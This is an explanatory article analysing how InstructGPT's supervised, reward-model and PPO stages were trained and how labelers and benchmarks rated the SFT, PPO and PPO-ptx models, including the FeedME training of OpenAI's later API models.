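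Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why they trained this model so briefly. One plausible reason is to keep its answers varied. PPO learns from differences among the answers it samples, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time gives it little to learn from. OpenAI had a related problem in its book project. When the team considered starting new rounds of reinforcement learning from earlier reinforcement-learned models, it noticed that those models had lost variety in unhelpful ways. At one point, its model was strongly biased toward summaries beginning "[X] reflects". The team therefore always started new rounds from the latest supervised model.

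For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried starting PPO from models fine-tuned for one or two epochs with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text, and had people rate the resulting models. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the choice seemed to make little difference overall. None of the published variants was trained for 16 epochs, as the SFT baseline was, so it is unknown whether that baseline would have been a better or worse starting point.

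PPO then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_{\text{PPO}}(z)\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward-model score $r(x,y)$ minus the KL penalty. The first average is over customer prompts $x$ and the model's answers $y$, and the second is over passages $z$ of pretraining text. The second average has weight $\gamma$, which is 27.8 for PPO-ptx and 0 for plain PPO. PPO starts from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the two-epoch model, and the penalty measures the distance from that same model throughout training.

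With its coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.02, the penalty leaves a lot of room. If $\gamma$ is 0, the model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model considers two answers equally likely and one scores a point higher, the ideal solution with $\beta=0.02$ makes the better answer $e^{50}$ times as probable, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The penalty was still necessary. People gave poor ratings to models trained without it ($\beta=0$), and also to models trained with a penalty a hundred times stronger ($\beta=2$). The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

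The supervised stage also influenced the reward model, since most of the outputs that labelers ranked came from SFT models, with some from PPO models. The demonstrations had a smaller role, which was to set the zero point of the reward model's scores. Only the differences between scores matter, so OpenAI shifted them all to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration.

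The paper gives two accounts of the reward model's starting point. The main text describes it as the SFT model with the output layer replaced, but according to the appendix, the final 6B reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, including reading-comprehension and science questions, "mostly for historical reasons". It therefore did not start from parameters trained on the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model, so the choice of starting point probably had little effect on InstructGPT.

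### Does a better supervised model make a better start?

OpenAI's clearest evidence on when to move from demonstrations to rankings comes from its book summarization project, where the same labelers produced both. On summaries of short passages, a 6B model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also faster to produce, taking about 1.8 minutes each, while demonstrations took 6.5. InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations are in the range where comparisons were a better use of labelers' time in the book project, although the right number may differ for a wider mix of tasks.

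*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges an assumption many developers have since made, that the supervised model with the best test scores will also be the best after reinforcement learning. The paper studies reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning typically rewards answers that a program can verify. Its experiments varied the number of distinct examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and in other cases the dataset itself. It warns that when separate teams optimize the two stages, gains in the first may not carry over to the second. OpenAI's decision to start PPO from a different model than the one it had tuned for the best answers is consistent with that warning, but can't confirm it without a PPO run from the 16-epoch model.

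Developers can also skip the supervised stage, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, using automatic checks on its answers to problems in areas such as math and programming. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, released alongside it, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of long reasoning.

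OpenAI could not easily have done the same in 2022. No program could check a short story or an advertisement, so the reward had to come from labelers' rankings, and labelers needed real attempts at the task to compare. But when GPT-3 was asked for a story about a frog, it produced more story assignments instead of a story.

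## How people rated the SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx models

OpenAI judged its models mainly by asking labelers which answers they preferred. Labelers preferred the PPO models to the SFT baseline, and the SFT baseline to GPT-3. The order was different on several narrower measures, including how often a model made things up.

### The rating test

The test set described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training. A labeler saw several models' answers to the same prompt, scored each one from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction. The labeler then ranked all the answers, and OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each comparison. For these ratings, it told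 labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which it had not done when they produced the training data.

The main result for each model is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer to the 175B SFT model's answer. OpenAI chose the 175B SFT model as the baseline, which has a win rate of 50% by definition, because it performed near the middle of the group.

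Ouyang and colleagues added two checks. Customers had written the test prompts for instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the ratings on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The team also hired a second group of labelers, through the same companies, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group.

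With this much disagreement, even a model that always wrote the better answer would lose some comparisons. Suppose each labeler independently picks the better of two answers with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. Under that assumption, 84% is the highest win rate a model could expect. The real ceiling is probably higher when one answer is much worse than the other, since labelers are then more likely to agree.

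### Win rates

Labelers rated GPT-3 lowest. Adding a few-shot prompt improved its ratings noticeably, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. PPO and PPO-ptx did about equally well, so mixing in pretraining text did not lower ratings much. The paper plots win rates for all three model sizes without printing the values, but it reports that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

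The exact figures in the text come from several different match-ups:

| First model | Second model | Labelers preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | SFT baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | SFT baseline | 29.8 ± 2% |
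| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | SFT baseline | 26.8 ± 2% |

The 85% figure measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the demonstrations. The 73.4% figure against the SFT baseline better measures how much the later stages contributed.

InstructGPT's lead over few-shot GPT-3 is about as large as its lead over the SFT baseline, although the SFT baseline ranked higher than few-shot GPT-3 in the main test. The margins of error overlap, so this discrepancy may be due to chance. Still, the similar leads suggest that the SFT model had a modest advantage over a carefully prompted GPT-3. Customers using the SFT model also did not have to write a few-shot prompt, and sparing them that work was a large part of the model's purpose.

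The models' ranking barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on those prompts. The held-out labelers had similar preferences to the original group.

#### The FLAN and T0 models

OpenAI fine-tuned two other 175B models, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are public collections of tasks. People rated both models below the SFT baseline and about the same as few-shot GPT-3, even though each had trained on 896,000 examples and the baseline had trained on about 204,000, counting repeats.

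Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as customers' requests.

The comparison of the SFT model with the FLAN and T0 models is the paper's best evidence for the value of the demonstrations. All three started from GPT-3 and learned by imitation, and OpenAI used the reward model to choose a version of each. The training settings differed somewhat, but the largest difference was the data. The small set of demonstrations written for the purpose produced a model more useful to customers than the far larger sets assembled from academic tasks did.

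### Where the order changes

#### Made-up information

Labelers also checked whether answers to closed-domain prompts contained information that was not in the prompt. The paper's text compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3, giving rates of 21% and 41%. A results table in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement includes the SFT model:

| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, closed-domain prompts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
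| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The two documents give different rates of made-up information for InstructGPT, and neither explains the difference. By either figure, the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations alone, made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT. InstructGPT was still an improvement on GPT-3.

The most likely explanation is the length of the answers. Most demonstrations were short, and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to invent a detail. Labelers might also prefer a fuller answer, such as InstructGPT's shopping list for stuffed zucchini, if they didn't check its amounts against the recipe. This is a guess, because the paper does not compare the lengths of the models' answers.

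#### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, labelers rated how the 175B versions of GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT continued 1,729 sentence openings, many of them offensive. They scored each continuation for toxicity and for how naturally it followed from the opening, then ranked the three. The SFT model was the least toxic, but its continuations were also the least natural and ranked last, below even GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text, which could explain its low toxicity.

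The toxicity scores below show in more detail how the 175B models responded to instructions. They come from the Perspective API, an automatic scorer, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

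When asked to be offensive, the PPO models became much more toxic, while the SFT model's toxicity changed little. The SFT model may just have been worse at following the instruction, rather than safer. OpenAI had not trained any of the models to refuse such requests.

#### Bias and certainty

The Winogender test measures gender bias by having a model assign probabilities to two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic who had completed "his" or "her" repair. Ouyang and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each model split its probability. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when the model is certain of one pronoun. The 175B GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits, equivalent to a split of about 79 to 21. The SFT model averaged 0.503, or about 89 to 11. PPO was in between at 0.618, and PPO-ptx roughly matched GPT-3 at 0.737.

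The SFT model was the most biased by this measure. But the measure counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype, and the paper notes that models trained on instructions seemed more certain in general. Sixteen passes over the same demonstrations could easily have made the SFT model more certain, since later researchers found overconfidence in models after long fine-tuning.

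#### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models trained as graders judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The percentages below are for the 175B models, prompted with six worked examples.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

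Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative. That share rose when the prompt also instructed models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With that instruction, 85.2% of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 20.6% were both true and informative.

These scores come from automatic grading, which overstated the PPO models' gains. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed this out, and the team thanks them in the acknowledgments of the NeurIPS version. Human graders found only small improvements over GPT-3, and the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. In the March 2022 version of the paper, the team wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version.

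#### Reading comprehension

The SFT baseline lost points on academic tests, as did PPO, whose losses are better known. DROP is a reading-comprehension test like SQuADv2, but its questions often require counting or comparing numbers. The scores below are for the 175B models and are out of 100.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no worked examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
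| SQuADv2, with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Without worked examples, the SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3 on DROP, and the plain PPO model scored only 2.7 points below the SFT model. The SFT model's deficit disappeared with four worked examples, so it seems to have kept the underlying ability. The scoring may explain part of the deficit, since it measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. A model that puts the right number in a full sentence loses points, and worked examples show it to give only the number.

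The SFT model's score on SQuADv2 dropped more at smaller sizes. Without worked examples, the 1.3B version fell from 52.0 to 36.9. But on QuAC, which asks a series of questions about one passage, the 175B SFT model beat GPT-3 by 45.2 to 42.6.

### What the gap between SFT and PPO measures

People rated the answers from OpenAI's full procedure higher than those from its SFT baseline. Because the PPO models also had advantages in data and computation, the ratings can't establish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The paper does not make this point, but it follows from how OpenAI set up the comparison.

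The largest difference between SFT and PPO training may be the prompts. The test used customer prompts, and PPO was trained on 31,144 prompts of that kind. The SFT baseline was trained on only 1,430, because labelers had written the other 89% of its training prompts. The median prompt was 49 tokens long in the test set and 62 in the PPO training set, but 283 in the supervised training set. An SFT model trained on demonstrations for 31,000 customer prompts might have closed part of the gap.

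The PPO models also benefited from many more human judgments. Labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,207 prompts, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 12 times as much computation as training the SFT baseline. OpenAI picked the final PPO models by human ratings, but the SFT baseline by reward-model score.

A developer with a reward model can train on new prompts without paying anyone to answer them, so PPO's larger supply of customer prompts was a practical advantage. But a developer deciding whether to buy more demonstrations or switch to reinforcement learning needs a comparison with equal labeling budgets, which the InstructGPT paper doesn't include.

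OpenAI's earlier book-summary project came closer to an equal comparison. Adding comparisons and reinforcement learning clearly improved its results more than adding the same number of demonstrations. This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT's whole advantage came from having more customer prompts. But the project covered only one task, and its result combines the effects of the comparisons and reinforcement learning. To separate them, researchers would need to train a supervised model using the same human judgments, for instance on the answers that labelers rated highest.

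Ouyang and colleagues do address the concern that the PPO models had merely learned the tastes of the labelers who trained them. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, which is good evidence against this. But the differences in prompts, data and computation would still affect the result, whoever did the rating.

It also doesn't rule out preferences that both groups shared. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned this preference. The published samples include no answers from the SFT baseline, so readers cannot check whether it hedged as much.

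### The models customers used

Most customers first used models other than the PPO models in the paper. OpenAI's announcement presented reinforcement learning from human feedback as the core technique and mentioned the API models' "slightly different training method" only in a footnote. The company later gave the details in a model index for researchers, which it has since removed.

| Model | Training method |
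|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | The same |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO |

OpenAI trained the first two with a method it called "FeedME". Labelers rated model answers for overall quality, and OpenAI fine-tuned on the answers that scored 7 out of 7 and on human-written demonstrations. Scale, which supplied some of the labelers, gives the same account of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

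FeedME needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict the next token of a good answer, but a model wrote some of the answers and people only approved them. This is usually a quicker way to get more demonstrations, because people rate answers instead of writing them. But it discards most of what labelers know. It leaves out both an answer rated 2 and an answer rated 6, so the model never learns that the second was much better. PPO can use that difference, because the reward model scores every answer.

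"Slightly different" therefore understated the difference, since FeedME leaves out the whole reinforcement learning stage. The description also misled some outside researchers. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected an earlier post about text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, which had treated the model as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since text-davinci-002 had only supervised training, reinforcement learning can't have caused this tendency. The SFT baseline's unusual certainty on the bias tests also suggests that such behavior can arise without reinforcement learning.

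Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may not isolate the effect of PPO, because the two may differ in their data as well as their method. OpenAI cautioned in the model index that it generally trained each model on the best datasets available at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, all three models were due to become unavailable on 4 January 2024, along with davinci-instruct-beta, the company's first instruction-following version of GPT-3.
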